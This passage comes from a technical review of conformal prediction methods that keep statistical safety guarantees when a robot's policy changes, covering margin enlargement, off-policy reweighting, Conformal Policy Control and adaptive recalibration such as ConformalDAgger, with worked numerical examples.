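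To rule this out, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume that, for any two policies π′ and π″ starting from the same state, the score under π′ exceeds the score under π″ by at most a finite number ρ(π′,π″). The margin for the new controller must then be at least q + ρ(new, old). With probability at least 1−δ over the calibration runs, the new controller keeps the robot in the safe set for the whole run in at least a fraction 1−α of cases, or makes it approach its target at the promised rate. This guarantee requires that the robot start inside the safe set and that the controller be able to satisfy the enlarged condition in every relevant state. Unlike the car planner, the method can start from an unsafe controller, although the guarantee then begins only with the first update.

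They compared four controllers on an inverted pendulum and in a planar maze with 17 round obstacles. Coverage is the share of runs in which the model error stayed within the margin.

| | No margin | Calibrated once | Recalibrated only | Recalibrated and enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, coverage | 0% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Pendulum, stable runs | 36% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Maze, coverage | – | 66.8% | 87.2% | 99.8% |
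| Maze, safe runs | 26.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The margin clearly matters, but these tests do not show that enlarging it prevented accidents. In the maze, the controller with 66.8% coverage also had no collisions. The barrier condition protects against an error in the worst direction, and most real errors are in other directions. The pendulum was chosen in an earlier study to demonstrate one-time calibration, so it was unlikely to expose that method's weakness.

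A larger margin can make the model less accurate. When a simulated quadcopter had to fly between columns, a large margin closed off its route, and it kept braking and turning sharply, which increased the model error. With a margin of 2, the quadcopter tried to avoid the whole group of columns. With the margin of 0.671 from a single calibration, it attempted the passage and got stuck. Repeated updates produced a margin that let it through safely. κ was 0.8 for the pendulum and 0.6 for the quadcopter. Both values are above the 1/3 that the convergence theorem allows, but the margins settled in practice.

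### Several margins at once

In a team of robots, changing the margin for one class of robot can change the errors of another. In *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, Daniel Cherenson and Dimitra Panagou give each class its own margin and choose the margins jointly. They turn each mission into one score per class, so the robots' errors within a mission may depend on one another in any way. The user can allow some robots to exceed their margin. For example, with five robots and one allowed to exceed it, the score is the fourth smallest of the five individual scores.

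An exact binomial calculation replaces the formula for the tightened error rate and requires 29 missions instead of 150 at α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. If no set of margins satisfies all the enlarged thresholds, the team returns to a cautious set that the engineer must know to be safe.

In one of Cherenson and Panagou's simulations, three light and three heavy drones carry a load together. The score is the largest difference between the force a drone commands and the force it produces. They derived sensitivities of 0.106 for the light drones and 0.324 for the heavy ones, so if only the heavy drones' margin changes, by 0.5 newtons, the heavy drones' threshold has to rise by about 0.16 newtons. They simulated pairs of missions with identical random influences but different margins, and every observed change in score stayed below the limits implied by these sensitivities. After five rounds of 500 missions,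 the light drones reached 99.9% and the heavy ones 96.1%, both above their 90% target.

These sensitivities are small because the drones' own dynamics damp out deviations and the force calculation restarts every tenth of a second. Cherenson and Panagou also knew the form of each error source and a bound on its size.

### How anyone could know the sensitivity

The general formulas for β combine limits on how strongly the robot, the people around it and the model errors respond to small changes. Engineers rarely know these limits, which is why they use conformal prediction. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues point out that β can grow exponentially with the length of the run, because the formula assumes that each small deviation keeps growing.

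In the car–pedestrian study, β can become large even when the engineer knows the dynamics exactly. If the car and the pedestrian stay at least 0.8 m apart, a displacement of the pedestrian can grow by up to 7.6% per step, so the formula gives a β of about 190 over 50 steps. A change of 0.05 m/s in the planned velocity would then add more than nine metres to the radius, compared with ten centimetres in the worked example above.

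Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore suggest estimating the sensitivities from data. The engineer computes the plan and the pedestrian's path for a grid of radii and takes the steepest slope between any two points. If the samples are dense enough, this gives a valid upper limit with probability 1−δ_β, and the confidence in the whole guarantee falls from 1−δ to 1−δ−δ_β. However, calculating the slope requires the same pedestrian's response to two different plans, which an engineer can observe directly only in a simulator.

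Some reactions have no finite sensitivity. For example, a pedestrian may cross if the gap in front of the car looks long enough and wait otherwise. A tiny change in the car's plan can reverse this decision and change the pedestrian's position by several metres.

The controllers in these studies differ only in their margin, so L describes how they change with that one number. Retraining a neural network changes all its weights. The theorem for barrier controllers measures the change by the largest difference in action over all the states the robot might reach. This difference can be close to the full range of actions even if the old and new networks nearly always agree, and nobody can check every possible camera image to find it.

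The engineer can accept a few exceptions instead. Suppose the score rises by more than M in at most a fraction η of runs. The threshold q + M then has coverage of at least 1−α−η, because a miss requires either an old score above q or a rise of more than M. If she fixes M and both policies in advance and finds no such rise in 300 paired simulator runs, she can conclude with 95% confidence that η is at most about 1% in the simulator. Applying this bound to the real robot requires a further assumption.

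### Distances between distributions

If M is zero, every run whose score rises counts as an exception. The share of exceptions can then be bounded by the total variation distance, which is the share of runs that differ when the old runs are paired with the new ones to match as many as possible. RCIP also uses this distance to compare real runs with calibrated ones. If the distance is at most d, the old threshold has coverage of at least 1−α−d under the new policy. With d = 0.05, the engineer can restore a 90% guarantee by calibrating for an error rate of 5%. If d is 0.1 or more, she cannot restore it this way.

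Small differences at each step can use up this allowance in a long task. Suppose that, after any given history, the old and new policies lead to distributions of the next state that differ by at most 0.01. Over 50 steps, these differences can add up to 0.5, which lowers a nominal 90% guarantee to 40%. Bounding the chance that paired runs of the two policies ever separate gives a slightly better result. This chance is at most 1 − 0.99^50, or about 0.395, which leaves a guarantee of about 50%.

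Total variation and score sensitivity suit different kinds of change. If a deterministic car always drives 0.05 m/s faster than before, none of its new runs is identical to an old one, so the total variation distance between the old and new runs is 1. A sensitivity of 2 would still limit the change in the score to 0.10 m. But if a policy chooses a different route in 1% of runs, the score may change enormously in those runs while the total variation is only 0.01. In the example with the reversed velocity, the old and new scores have no values in common, so the distance is 1 and no correction of this type can help.

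The f-divergences are a broader family of distances. Each one averages a convex function of the ratio between a run's new and old probabilities. Cauchois and colleagues use them to calculate how low a threshold's coverage could fall if the shift stays within a chosen distance, and widen their prediction sets accordingly.

The choice of divergence can matter a great deal in long tasks. Suppose both policies add normally distributed noise to a single control value, and their average actions always differ by 2.5% of the noise's standard deviation. The total variation per step is again 0.01. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common f-divergence, is about 0.0003 per step. It also adds up along a run, to about 0.016 over 50 steps. The lowest coverage z that is compatible with this value satisfies

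z·ln(z/0.9) + (1−z)·ln((1−z)/0.1) = 0.016,

which gives about 84%, where adding the total variation of each step gave 40%. For small shifts, the loss of coverage grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps instead of the number itself. But this divergence becomes infinite if the new policy can produce runs that were impossible under the old one, as retraining easily does.

All these corrections are conservative because they guard against the worst distribution within the chosen distance. An engineer who knows how much more or less likely each old run is under the new policy can reweight the runs and be much less conservative. If she knows neither those likelihood ratios nor a distance, she can update the threshold during deployment, but the usual guarantee then covers only the long-run average.

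### Certificates from simulation

The same reasoning applies when an engineer moves a fixed policy from a simulator to a real robot. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) uses simulated runs to bound a policy's expected cost, cost quantiles and probability of failure. These bounds can be adjusted for a shift between simulation and reality if the engineer states how large the shift may be. For example, if 300 simulated runs produce no failures, the failure rate in the simulator is at most about 1% with 95% confidence. If the real distribution of runs is within a total variation distance of 0.04 from the simulated one, the real failure rate is at most about 5% with the same confidence.

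More simulated runs can reduce the 1% but not the 4%. The engineer needs real runs to justify the 4%, and if she has enough of them, she can estimate the failure rate directly. Stating the shift is most useful for showing how much simulator error the certificate can tolerate. If the robot must succeed in 90% of runs, the certificate in the example holds for a total variation of up to 0.09.

### Calibrating for every state a planner might choose

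Calibrating for all policies at once can sometimes avoid the shift altogether. *Perceive with Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) does this for a robot that detects obstacles with a learned perception system and plans its path around them. The planner's route determines where the robot sees each obstacle from, so testing the detector along one planner's routes gives little information about how it will perform along another's.

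Dixit and colleagues treat a whole environment as one data point. They run the detector from many positions in each calibration environment and find how much they must enlarge the detected obstacles to contain the real ones. The largest enlargement needed at any position is the environment's score. If a detected table needs 5 cm of enlargement from most of the room but 40 cm from one corner, the score is 40 cm. In a new environment, the robot enlarges every obstacle it detects by the usual order statistic of these scores.

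With the promised probability, the enlarged obstacles then contain the real ones from every position of the kind tested. The engineer can therefore replace or retrain the planner without recalibrating, as long as the new one avoids the enlarged obstacles and keeps to such positions. However, the robot has to allow for the worst viewpoint in the room even if it never goes there, which may close off narrow passages.

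The environments must still come from the same distribution as the calibration environments, and the obstacles must not react to the robot. A table stays in place whichever way the robot approaches, so an engineer can test every route through a room using one recording of it. But a pedestrian's path depends on the car's route, so the engineer would have to observe how the pedestrian responds to every plan the car might choose.

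## Reweighting old rollouts to certify a new policy

If a car has varied its driving from run to run, its records show how pedestrians respond to several plans. If a new policy chooses among the same plans in different proportions, the engineer can reuse the old runs by giving more weight to those that the new policy would produce more often than the old one. To do this, she needs to know how likely each policy is to take the recorded actions. She does not need to know how strongly pedestrians react, and she does not have to enlarge the threshold for the worst case.

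### A weighted quantile

Tibshirani and colleagues introduced weighted conformal prediction in 2019. The weight w_i of calibration example i is its probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. For continuous quantities, densities replace the probabilities. The new run has a weight w_new, defined in the same way. Calibration score i then receives the probability

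w_i / (w_1 + … + w_N + w_new).

The method assigns the rest of the probability to the new run and sets that run's unknown score to infinity. The threshold is the smallest score at which the accumulated probability reaches 1−α. With 19 equal weights and α = 0.1, this is again the 18th smallest score.

Suppose a delivery robot can go through a quiet corridor or a crowded lobby. The old policy takes the corridor in 75% of runs, and the new one takes it in 50%. A corridor run then has a weight of 0.50/0.75 = 2/3, and a lobby run has a weight of 0.50/0.25 = 2. If the 19 calibration runs include 15 through the corridor and four through the lobby, their weights add up to 18. A new run through the lobby brings the total to 20. Each old lobby run counts for 10% of that total, each corridor run for 3.3%, and the infinite score for 10%. To reach 90%, the engineer needs all 19 calibration scores, so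 the threshold rises from the 18th smallest score to the largest. For a target of 91%, no finite threshold exists.

With exact weights, marginal coverage under the new policy is at least 1−α. If the engineer has to estimate the weights, coverage can fall below that level by at most half their average absolute error under the old policy. An average error of 0.1 can thus lower coverage by up to five percentage points.

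### Why the dynamics cancel

The probability of a rollout is a product of the probability of its starting state, the probability of each action in the state where the robot takes it, and the probability of each next state. The engineer usually knows only the action probabilities. But the same state and action lead to the same distribution of next states under both policies, so the unknown factors cancel when she divides one rollout probability by the other. What remains is

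w = ∏ₜ π_new(aₜ | xₜ) / π_old(aₜ | xₜ),

where xₜ is the state, aₜ is the action, and the product runs over all steps.

Kuipers, Tumu and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, show that other agents' policies cancel as well, as long as only the engineer's own robots change theirs. The other agents may respond to the change, because their response is part of the factors that cancel. A pedestrian who suddenly decides to cross is therefore not a problem for reweighting, even though no finite sensitivity exists for that pedestrian.

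The actions in the old rollouts must depend only on recorded information. This holds if the old policy was a network whose inputs the robot logged. It may not hold if a person gave the demonstrations, because they might have slowed down for a child outside the camera's view. The person's action probabilities are also unknown, so the engineer would have to estimate them.

### What happens over many steps

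Suppose the old policy makes a certain choice in five out of six cases, and the new policy always makes it. The ratio is then 1.2 at each step where the old policy made this choice, and 0 at every other step. Over 20 steps, a rollout has a weight of zero unless it made this choice at every step, in which case its weight is 1.2²⁰, or about 38. About one rollout in 38 does this, so about ten out of 400 have a nonzero weight. Ten are barely enough for 90% coverage, with the largest of their scores as the threshold. Over 30 steps, fewer than two of the 400 would have a nonzero weight on average.

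The loss of effective sample size is smaller if the new policy keeps some of the old one's randomness. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability and the new one chooses them with probabilities of 60% and 40%. Each step then multiplies a rollout's weight by 1.2 or 0.8. A common measure of effective sample size divides the squared sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. For 400 rollouts, it gives about 183 after 20 steps and about eight after 100.

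For the two noisy policies of the previous section, whose average actions differed by 2.5% of the noise's standard deviation, the effective sample size after reweighting 50-step rollouts is 97% of the original. But if the average actions differ by half a standard deviation at every step, the engineer needs about 270,000 times as many rollouts for the same effective sample size.

### Actions missing from the record

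The method fails when the new policy takes actions that the old policy never takes, because the calibration data contain no information about their consequences. A deterministic old policy takes only one action in each state, so if the new policy always chooses a different action at some step, every recorded rollout has a weight of zero.

A deterministic new policy doesn't cause this problem if there are only a few discrete actions and the old policy sometimes took each one, as in the 20-step example. It does with continuous actions, because a noisy old policy almost never outputs exactly the torque the new policy would choose.

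Kuipers and colleagues suggest adding Gaussian noise so that every action has some probability. The noise must be large compared with the difference between the policies, and larger still in longer tasks. Suppose both policies have the same noise and their average positions differ by 1 mm in one coordinate at each of 50 steps. With a noise standard deviation of 7 mm, the effective sample size is about 36% of the number of rollouts, but a robot threading a needle can't tolerate that much noise. With a standard deviation of 1 mm, the percentage is practically zero.

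### Predicting the outcome for a single system

Zhang, Shi and Luo (2023, first circulated in 2022), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction*, predict the outcome of a new policy from each starting state. Having the new policy choose an action in each recorded situation, and keeping only the runs where it matches the recorded action, does not always produce suitable data. For the delivery robot, this keeps half of the corridor runs and half of the lobby runs, so the mix stays at 75% to 25%.

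Zhang, Shi and Luo instead draw the comparison action from an auxiliary policy, which chooses each action in proportion to the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. For the robot, this ratio is 2/3 for the corridor and 2 for the lobby, so the auxiliary policy picks the corridor 25% of the time and the lobby 75%. Matched runs through the corridor make up 18.75% of all runs, as do matched runs through the lobby, so the matched runs are split evenly, as they would be under the new policy. The method may keep more runs from some starting states than from others, so it corrects for this with weights that depend only on the starting state.

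The coverage guarantee holds for any sample size if the engineer knows the old policy's probabilities, but only in the limit of large samples if she estimates them. She would keep 37.5% of the delivery robot's runs for a single choice, but only about 15 out of 2,000 for five independent choices of this kind. Zhang, Shi and Luo also offer a version that uses all the runs with fractional weights and one that repeats the random selection and combines the intervals. Both versions reduce the problem but do not remove it.

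In simulations with one or two decisions and a 90% target, these methods reached the target in most cases, while simple matching fell clearly short. They also generally reached it with three to five decisions, though Zhang, Shi and Luo say the method would be inefficient over long horizons. The researchers then applied the method to data from a short-video platform's test of pop-up windows recommending its search function. Four versions covered between 89.6% and 91.0% of the users' later search frequencies, but neither this experiment nor the simulations involved a robot.

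### Predicting the paths of several agents

Kuipers and colleagues predict complete trajectories for a group of agents. The delivery robot chose its route before setting off, but here the weight of a new rollout depends on actions not yet taken. Each possible trajectory therefore has its own threshold, and there are far too many trajectories to check. They instead use the largest weight of any trajectory in the prediction set. A larger w_new gives the infinite score more probability and can only raise the threshold, so the resulting set contains the exact set.

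The largest weight is unknown too. Kuipers and colleagues search for it by sampling trajectories from a learned model of the system. If the search misses the maximum, the set may be too small and the guarantee no longer strictly holds.

They tested the method in two simulators. In the first, three moving particles had to cover three landmarks without colliding, and one particle changed its policy to move downwards more often. The target was 95% coverage for predictions of eight and twelve steps. The method reached this target when the added probability of moving downwards was at most 0.2, but fell below it at higher values. Ordinary conformal prediction already missed the target at 0.1, and its coverage dropped by up to 20% across the tests. The weighted threshold was infinite for up to 6.6% of test cases. The resulting prediction sets contain every trajectory, so they can raise the measured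 coverage but are useless as predictions.

The second simulator, F1TENTH, has three race cars and is the closest that the reweighting experiments come to a robot. One car's rate of random actions rose from 20% to as much as 70%, and the method predicted all three cars' positions over four time steps. At 70%, coverage was 95.5% with reweighting and 93.0% without. Calibration on runs of the new policy gave 94.2%, so the shift accounts for only about one percentage point of the shortfall without reweighting. The search for the largest weight used the simulator that produced the data, an advantage that an engineer with a real car wouldn't have.

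### When earlier data shape later inputs

So far, the new policy has been fixed before calibration. A robot that learns by trying out grasps may instead choose each new grasp using all its earlier results. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) calls this multistep feedback covariate shift. The first n examples are independent draws from one distribution. After that, the distribution of each new input may depend on everything observed before, but the distribution of the outcome for a given input must stay fixed.

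Their general theorem weights each example by the probability that it came last, given the collection of examples but not their order. For exchangeable data, every example is equally likely to have come last, so the theorem gives the ordinary threshold. For other data, the exact calculation compares all possible orderings, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for just 20 examples, and requires knowing the probability of each. Prinster and colleagues derive practical versions for cases where a system chooses its own inputs by a known rule. They tested these versions on simulated protein design and on active learning, in which a model selects its own training examples, but not on robots.

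The fixed relation between input and outcome is plausible for a single grasp if the input describes the object and the chosen grip, at least until the gripper wears out. It is less plausible for one step of a longer task. Suppose a closed microwave looks the same whichever bowl is inside. The old policy put the metal bowl in it in 2% of runs, and the new one does in 20%. The image of the closed door is equally common under both policies, so its weight is 1, but damage given that image is ten times as likely under the new policy. Weights for whole rollouts correct this, because the choice of bowl is part of the rollout.

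People can also break the assumption by learning how the car behaves. If the input includes the car's whole plan, a pedestrian may react to the car during a run without changing how the plan relates to the outcome. But pedestrians who notice over several weeks that the car always gives way may start to step out earlier. The same plan then leads to different outcomes, and neither kind of weight accounts for this change.

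### Conformal Policy Control

An engineer can also use the weights to decide how far a new policy may depart from the old one. If she estimates the risk of many candidates and deploys the safe-looking one that departs furthest, it may look safe only by chance, as with RCIP's many settings. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) make the choice of policy part of the calibration in *Conformal Policy Control*.

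They start from a safe policy π₀, whose average loss is at most α, and a new policy π that someone has optimised for performance. The loss lies between 0 and a maximum B, and may for example be 1 if the robot drops an object and 0 otherwise. A number β limits how much likelier than under the safe policy an action may be:

π_β(a | x) ∝ min( π(a | x), β·π₀(a | x) ).

The probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. Setting β to the smallest ratio between the two policies gives back the safe policy, and setting it to the largest gives the new one. Suppose a robot can lift a bowl in three ways, and only the fast grip ever fails, dropping the bowl 40% of the time.

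| | Safe policy | New policy | Ratio | β = 2 | β = 2.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow grip | 80% | 20% | 0.25 | 33% | 31% |
| Side grip | 15% | 30% | 2 | 50% | 47% |
| Fast grip | 5% | 50% | 10 | 17% | 22% |
| Risk of a drop | 2% | 20% | – | 6.7% | 9.0% |

To find β, the engineer tries candidate values from smallest to largest. For each one, she reweights the losses recorded under the safe policy and adds an imaginary example with the maximum loss B and the largest weight any action could have. She stops as soon as the weighted average exceeds α and keeps the last value that passed. If 400 runs of the safe policy use the three grips in their expected proportions and include eight drops, a limit of α = 10% gives a β of about 2.9. With unlimited data, it would be 3.3.

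The robot can draw an action from the new policy, accept it with probability min(1, β·π₀/π), and draw again after a rejection, so it doesn't have to compute the rescaled probabilities. At β = 2, it accepts one in five draws of the fast grip. The engineer can change the risk limit later without retraining either policy.

### What the guarantee promises

Prinster and colleagues prove that the average loss under the chosen policy is at most

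α + max(α, B−α)·ε,

where ε is the average relative change in β when one calibration example replaces another. With α = 0.1, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 14.5%. The proof needs the policy to change smoothly with β, which the limit on the ratio ensures, whatever the environment is like. The loss itself doesn't have to be smooth.

This guarantee is marginal too, so a particular calibration set may yield a policy with a risk above the guaranteed level. Both policies must give positive probability to the same actions, which the engineer can ensure by mixing a little of the safe policy into the new one. The situations must keep coming from the same distribution, and the first policy must be safe. The theorem also assumes exact weights, but these take too much computation after several rounds of improvement. The experiments therefore treat all earlier data as draws from a mixture of the past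 policies and estimate the largest weight from a sample.

### Four experiments without a robot

No robot acts in the experiments in *Conformal Policy Control*, although one of its data sets is called Robot Arm Kinematics. That data set is a table of 8,192 rows that relate the joint angles of an eight-link arm to the distance of its tip. Each action chooses a row for a regression model to learn from. Prinster and colleagues created an artificial safety limit by marking rows with unusual combinations of values as likely to be infeasible. Choosing such a row only made the measurement noisier. They set up the other two data sets, on aircraft wings and medical spending, in the same way. Starting from 48 examples and choosing ten more, the method kept the rate of infeasible choices at its 20% limit on all three data sets while the prediction error fell, in some cases below the error without the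 limit.

In a harder test, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols for an artificial problem modelled on protein design. Without control, the share of infeasible sequences quickly rose above 80%. With control, the share followed the chosen limit. When that limit was above 60%, the best results were also slightly better than without control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. A limit that high would be of little use for a robot that can cause damage.

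The third test searched for the maximum of a function of two variables with unknown constraints. Violations stayed well below the 40% limit at all three settings of the search method, whereas the same search without control exceeded it. The results with control were comparable or better. The remaining experiment, which filtered false claims out of medical answers, tested a related method for choosing a threshold and did not control a policy.

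### From single choices to rollouts

In all these tests, each choice has an immediate outcome, and the program can reject a choice before it takes effect. A robot can likewise reject a single action or a plan fixed in advance. But it cannot reject a rollout it has already carried out, so if later actions depend on later observations, it would have to apply the limit β at every step.

The weight of a rollout is then again a product over its steps. Even a limit of 1.2 per step permits weights of 38 or more over 20 steps, so a few of the safe policy's rollouts could determine β. The guarantee also becomes more sensitive to changes in β. Prinster and colleagues' general theorem allows for policies that change faster with β, but over a 20-step rollout it would raise the relative change to the 20th power. If exchanging one calibration rollout changed β by 0.5%, a nominal 10% risk would become a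 bound of about 19%. If it changed β by 5%, the bound would exceed 100%.

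## Updating the calibration during deployment

If an engineer knows too little about a shift to reweight old runs or enlarge the threshold in advance, she can still correct the threshold while the robot runs. She enlarges the prediction sets when they have missed the right answer more often than allowed and shrinks them when they have missed it less often. This approach doesn't assume a base distribution, so its guarantee still holds when rollouts drift from earlier data. However, it guarantees only an average error rate over many steps.

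### A threshold that reacts to errors

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, form each prediction set as in split conformal prediction, but with an adjustable error rate α_t in place of the fixed target α. Once the right answer is known, err_t is 1 if the set missed it and 0 otherwise. The next error rate is

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers α_t by 0.045, which makes the next set larger. A step without a miss raises it by 0.005, so nine such steps offset one miss.

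The adjustable rate is only a setting, and it can leave the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the set contains every possible answer and cannot miss, so α_t rises again. Above 1, the set is empty and must miss, so α_t falls. Since no update is larger than γ, α_t always stays between −γ and 1+γ. Adding up the first T updates gives

α_{T+1} = α₁ + γ(Tα − number of misses).

The average error therefore exceeds α by exactly (α₁ − α_{T+1})/(γT), which is negative if there are too few misses. The limits on α_t mean that the difference, in either direction, is at most

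(max(α₁, 1−α₁) + γ) / (γT).

With α = α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, this bound is 0.19 after 100 steps and 0.019 after 1,000. The same derivation gives a tighter limit on how far the average error can exceed α, which is the harmful direction. Because α_t can fall at most 0.15 below its starting value, this excess is at most 0.03 after 100 steps and 0.003 after 1,000.

This argument uses no probability theory. It holds for any sequence of observations, including those made after the robot's own mistakes, a change of policy or a change in how pedestrians behave. It also holds for a useless predictor. A method that returns every possible action on nine steps out of ten and an empty set on the tenth has an average error of exactly 10%.

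A smaller step size makes the sets steadier but slower to adapt. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 to predict share-price volatility from years of daily data. Coverage over moving windows of 500 days stayed close to 90%, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed threshold failed. Few robot tasks have that many steps. With this step size, the general bound after 100 steps is 1.81, which is too large to constrain an error rate, and even the tighter limit allows the error rate to exceed its target by 0.21.

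### What the average leaves open

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than those for smaller departures from exchangeability, because coverage holds only on average over the stream of data. The guarantee does not limit the chance that a given rollout fails. If a robot's prediction set misses the right action once in every ten-step rollout, the average error is 10%, but every rollout would count as a failure under KnowNo's guarantee.

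Misses can also cluster at the most dangerous moment. Suppose a task has 100 steps, with α = α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05 as before. If there are no misses in the first 80 steps, α_t rises to 0.5 and the sets shrink. The robot then reaches the microwave, and its sets can miss the right action 12 times in a row before α_t falls below zero. For the last eight steps, the sets contain every action. The average error is 12%, within the limit of 13%. The theorem allows this case, although it is extreme, since the scores in the first 80 steps would have to stay below a falling threshold.

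The engineer could treat each rollout as one time step and set err_t to 1 if any set in the rollout missed. The bound would then apply to the share of rollouts with a miss. But the threshold would change only between rollouts, so it could not respond to a problem during one. The limit on excess errors would also take 100 rollouts to fall to 0.03.

### Labels that arrive only now and then

Adaptive conformal inference needs the correct label after every step. A robot learning from a person rarely gets it, because the person would have to specify an action for every observation. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with ConformalDAgger, which adds calibrated uncertainty to DAgger, a method that collects expert labels for the states the robot visits.

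ConformalDAgger builds on quantile tracking, which updates the threshold q_t directly:

q_{t+1} = q_t + γ(err_t − α).

The threshold remains finite, whereas adaptive conformal inference can produce a prediction set of unlimited size after a few misses. When labels are intermittent, Zhao and colleagues update the threshold only at steps with a label and divide γ by p_t, the probability of receiving one. If the expert supplies a label at one step in five, each correction is five times as large, so the average correction stays the same.

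For scores between 0 and B and constant γ and p, Zhao and colleagues bound the difference between the average error and α by (B + γ/p)/(γT). With B = 1, γ = 0.05 and T = 100, the bound is 0.21 if every step receives a label and 0.25 if one step in five does. If only one step in a hundred does, it exceeds 1. They state the bound without qualification, but their proof averages over which steps receive labels, so the bound applies to the expected error and not to the error in every run. In a run with no labels, the threshold never changes and the sets may miss every time.

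Rare labels also allow longer runs of misses. In tests on Amazon's share price, a neural network's forecasts had an average coverage of 90.3% with labels at 90% of steps and 90.2% with labels at 10% of steps, but the longest run of misses increased from an average of about three steps to 29.

### How ConformalDAgger decides to ask

For each component of an action, such as the gripper's next horizontal position, ConformalDAgger tracks one threshold below the robot's prediction and one above it. The interval between them should contain the expert's action. The robot asks for help when the intervals become too large.

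The size of these intervals depends on past labels, not on the current observation, so an unfamiliar observation alone does not make the robot ask the expert. The robot must first receive corrections that differ from its predictions, so the expert must sometimes intervene without being asked. Zhao and colleagues model these interventions as random, with a known probability, but real people are more likely to step in when they see a mistake. Labels that fall outside the intervals would then be overrepresented, and the robot would tend to ask more often than necessary.

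In their main simulation, a robot arm carries a cup to a goal. Zhao and colleagues trained the first policy on ten demonstrations and retrained it after each of 15 episodes. At episode 5, the expert began to prefer a different goal. They compared ConformalDAgger with three other methods:

- SafeDAgger asks when a classifier predicts that the robot's action will differ too much from the expert's.
- LazyDAgger also uses this classifier, but once the expert has taken over, it returns control only when the two actions are very close.
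- EnsembleDAgger uses the classifier together with the disagreement between several policies trained for the same task.

When the expert had a 20% chance of giving unrequested help at each step, the expert intervened in about 20% of steps before the change. In the episode when the change occurred, this share rose to about 60% with ConformalDAgger but stayed near 30% with EnsembleDAgger. ConformalDAgger's miscoverage peaked at 40% and settled at 20%, while the baseline's peaked at 100% and settled at 40%. ConformalDAgger's retrained policies adapted faster than those of EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger, and it needed fewer interventions than LazyDAgger.

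These results depend on a hand-tuned limit on interval size. With half the limit used in the main comparison, the robot asked for help 70–80% of the time even before the expert changed goals. The guarantee also helps little here, because the thresholds reset at the start of each episode and each attempt at the task lasts at most 100 steps. In tests with more frequent labels and an unchanging expert, the intervals became too small and miscoverage rose above the target.

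Zhao and colleagues also used a real seven-joint arm to wipe a marker line off a whiteboard. They trained it on 50 demonstrations of straight wiping, then had the expert switch to a zigzag. The interface prompted the expert for input at random 20% of the time, in addition to the robot's own requests. ConformalDAgger made clearly more requests after the switch. LazyDAgger did too, but not reliably in every episode, and EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger made only slightly more. After 25 runs and one round of retraining, the ConformalDAgger policy produced a more distinct zigzag than the EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger policies, though this was a visual comparison.

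### A change of expert and a wrong action

When the expert switches to a zigzag, the right action changes even in states the robot knows well. A wrong action may instead take the robot to an unfamiliar state, although what the expert would do there has not changed. ConformalDAgger's advantage in the cup and whiteboard tests concerns the first kind of shift. EnsembleDAgger does poorly under this shift because all its policies learned the old strategy, so they can agree and all be wrong. In an unfamiliar state, though, the policies may disagree before anyone supplies a label.

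In the cup task, the test closest to the second kind of shift moved the robot's starting position. ConformalDAgger and EnsembleDAgger performed about equally well, and only marginally better than the other two methods. In another simulation, where the robot had to place a nut on a peg, the initial policy was unreliable even without a shift. ConformalDAgger collected more labels than the other methods, and its retrained policy succeeded more often without help. This suggests that the method can also help with the robot's own errors, though it needs more labels to do so.

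### Switching to a safer policy

The robot can also respond to a rising threshold by acting more cautiously, without asking anyone. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (Huang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) tests this on a simulated car on a four-lane highway. The car has two policies, one trained to drive fast and avoid collisions, and the other trained only to avoid collisions. A separate network predicts how close the nearest car will be three steps later, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means contact. Quantile tracking sets a margin for the prediction's error, and the car uses the second policy whenever the prediction plus the margin reaches a chosen limit.

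Suppose the limit is 0.4 and the predicted closeness is 0.25. With a margin of 0.05, the car uses the fast policy. If recent predictions have been poor and the margin has grown to 0.2, it uses the safe policy in the same situation.

Huang and colleagues prove that over any W consecutive steps, the average error exceeds the target by at most (B + η)/(ηW), where η is the step size. If η is a tenth of B, this bound is 0.275 for 40 steps. It limits how often the predictions err by more than the margin, not how often the car crashes. It would hold even if the car ignored the margin and always drove fast, because it applies to any sequence of bounded scores. A second result, also about prediction errors, assumes that the policy is "eventually safe", meaning that the error rate falls below the target if the margin stays large for long enough.

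The evidence for fewer collisions therefore comes from the experiments. Huang and colleagues trained the policies and the predictor at speeds of 20–30 m/s, then raised the maximum speed. Each run ended at a collision or after 40 seconds, and the table gives averages over 500 runs.

| Policy | Up to 30 m/s | Up to 40 m/s | Up to 50 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 33.6 s at 29.0 m/s | 19.4 s at 35.1 m/s | 13.3 s at 36.0 m/s |
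| Trained with the margin as an input | 32.2 s at 29.4 m/s | 25.0 s at 32.1 m/s | 20.1 s at 34.0 m/s |
| Switching | 38.7 s at 24.2 m/s | 37.8 s at 23.9 m/s | 34.9 s at 25.3 m/s |

Part of the switching policy's advantage comes from driving more slowly. But at a maximum of 40 m/s, it was faster than five alternatives at the same collision frequency, including the same rule without the margin. The policy in the middle row learned to use the margin through reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues suspect that it did worse because the margin was always small in training, so it never learned what to do when the margin was large.

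Huang and colleagues also tested the switching method on a four-legged robot that estimates its position with a camera and can lose track when it moves fast. On three closed paths, with three repetitions each, the robot generally ended closer to its starting point with the margin than without it, usually after a slightly longer run. The predictor produced so many false alarms that they had to add a rule for ignoring some of them.

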